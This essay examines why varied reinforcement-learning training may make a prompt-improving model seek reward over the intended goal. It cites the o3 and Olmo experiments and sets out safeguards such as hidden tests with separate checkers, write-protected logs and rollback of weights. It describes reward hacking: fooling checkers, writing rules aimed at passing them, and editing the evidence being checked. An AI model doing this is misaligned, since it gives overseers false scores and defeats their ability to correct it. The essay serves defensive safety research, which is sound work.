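Training on many kinds of task stops an improver from memorising one good set of instructions, but it may also encourage the improver to pursue reward regardless of what the task was meant to achieve. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in every environment. One such strategy is to work out what earns reward and do that.

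A simplified calculation, not taken from the framework, shows the logic. Suppose training has 1,000 updates, and each update that rewards a strategy makes it 1% more common. A skill that suits one family of tasks benefits only from that family's updates, while seeking reward benefits from all of them. Suppose also that seeking reward starts 1,000 times rarer than each skill.

| Task families | Updates per skill | Growth of each skill | Growth of reward-seeking | Reward-seeking at the end |
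|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 145 times | 21,000 times | 7 times rarer than each skill |
| 10 | 100 | 2.7 times | 21,000 times | 8 times more common |

Reward-seeking is the same in both rows. It overtakes the skills in the second row because each skill gets less practice. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, shows the same trade-off, where more varied training can make up for reward-seeking being rarer at the start. A reader's comment on it adds that reward-seeking has to transfer between tasks more easily than the model can learn each task's own skills.

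For an improver, the worrying strategy might be to infer from the record what the checker rewards, then write instructions aimed at passing it. This strategy works for algebra, databases and household tasks, but so does the one developers want, which is to find the most common cause of failure and write a rule for it. When checkers are accurate, both strategies earn the same reward, so the prediction gives no reason to expect the bad one to beat the good one. The prediction matters when checkers have flaws, and across dozens of task families some will.

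Evidence about real models is mixed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one behavior and its users or developers wanted another, then measured which one it chose. Later versions more often chose the behavior the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find it. The two models differ in many ways besides the amount of reinforcement learning, so the results don't show which conditions matter. Neither experiment varied the number of task families, so neither tests the prediction directly.

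Giving the task families different kinds of checker is probably better than returning to a narrow set of tasks, which would again produce an improver that memorises. A trick that fools one checker would then fail on most of the others, but the improver would still have an incentive to study each checker afresh. A developer could therefore include some tasks where the improver can raise the visible score without achieving the real goal, and measure the real goal with a test that is never used for reward.

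### Safeguards and their limits

**Hidden tests.** The Red Queen system keeps part of its data out of the search, which a fair test of compounding also requires. A hidden test needs a different checker as well as new problems to catch a false score. A thousand more problems with the original checker would not expose the list of whole numbers, but a program that substitutes every listed solution back into the equation would do so immediately. A hidden test can still miss rare harm. If a bad rule spoils one answer in a hundred, a test of 100 problems has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 problems.

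The developer also has to keep the test and its checker somewhere the model cannot write to, and preferably cannot read. File permissions protect them better than an instruction not to touch them. The logs need the same protection, because a secure checker is useless if the model can edit the evidence being checked.

A rule such as Self-Harness's, which accepts an edit only if scores don't fall on either of two sets of tasks, blocks many harmful edits. But it can't block an edit that raises both scores by fooling the checker, and it then blocks the removal of that edit because the scores would fall. When developers repair a checker, they should discard every score from the old version, as the Red Queen system does, and make the current strategy compete again under the new version. A person can also read each edit before it takes effect. This is practical for ten edits to a page of instructions,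 but not for the tens of thousands that a training run produces, so people will usually read the final strategy and a sample of the rest.

Saving every version lets a developer trace a bad rule to the round that introduced it. Suppose someone discovers in round 20 that an edit from round 3 exploited the checker. Going back to round 2 discards 17 rounds of other work. Deleting only the bad line keeps that work, but some later rules may exist only because of that line, and the loop chose all of them using false scores. The safest course is to restore round 2 and retest the later edits one at a time, which takes a lot of compute if there are many.

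Restoring the old instructions is not enough if the improver's weights have changed. If training rewarded it for exploiting the checker, it will probably write a similar rule again, so the developer needs a saved copy of its weights from before training began rewarding the exploit. Going back to that copy can't undo the effects of answers that users have already relied on, which is a reason to test a new strategy on a small share of the work before using it for all of it.
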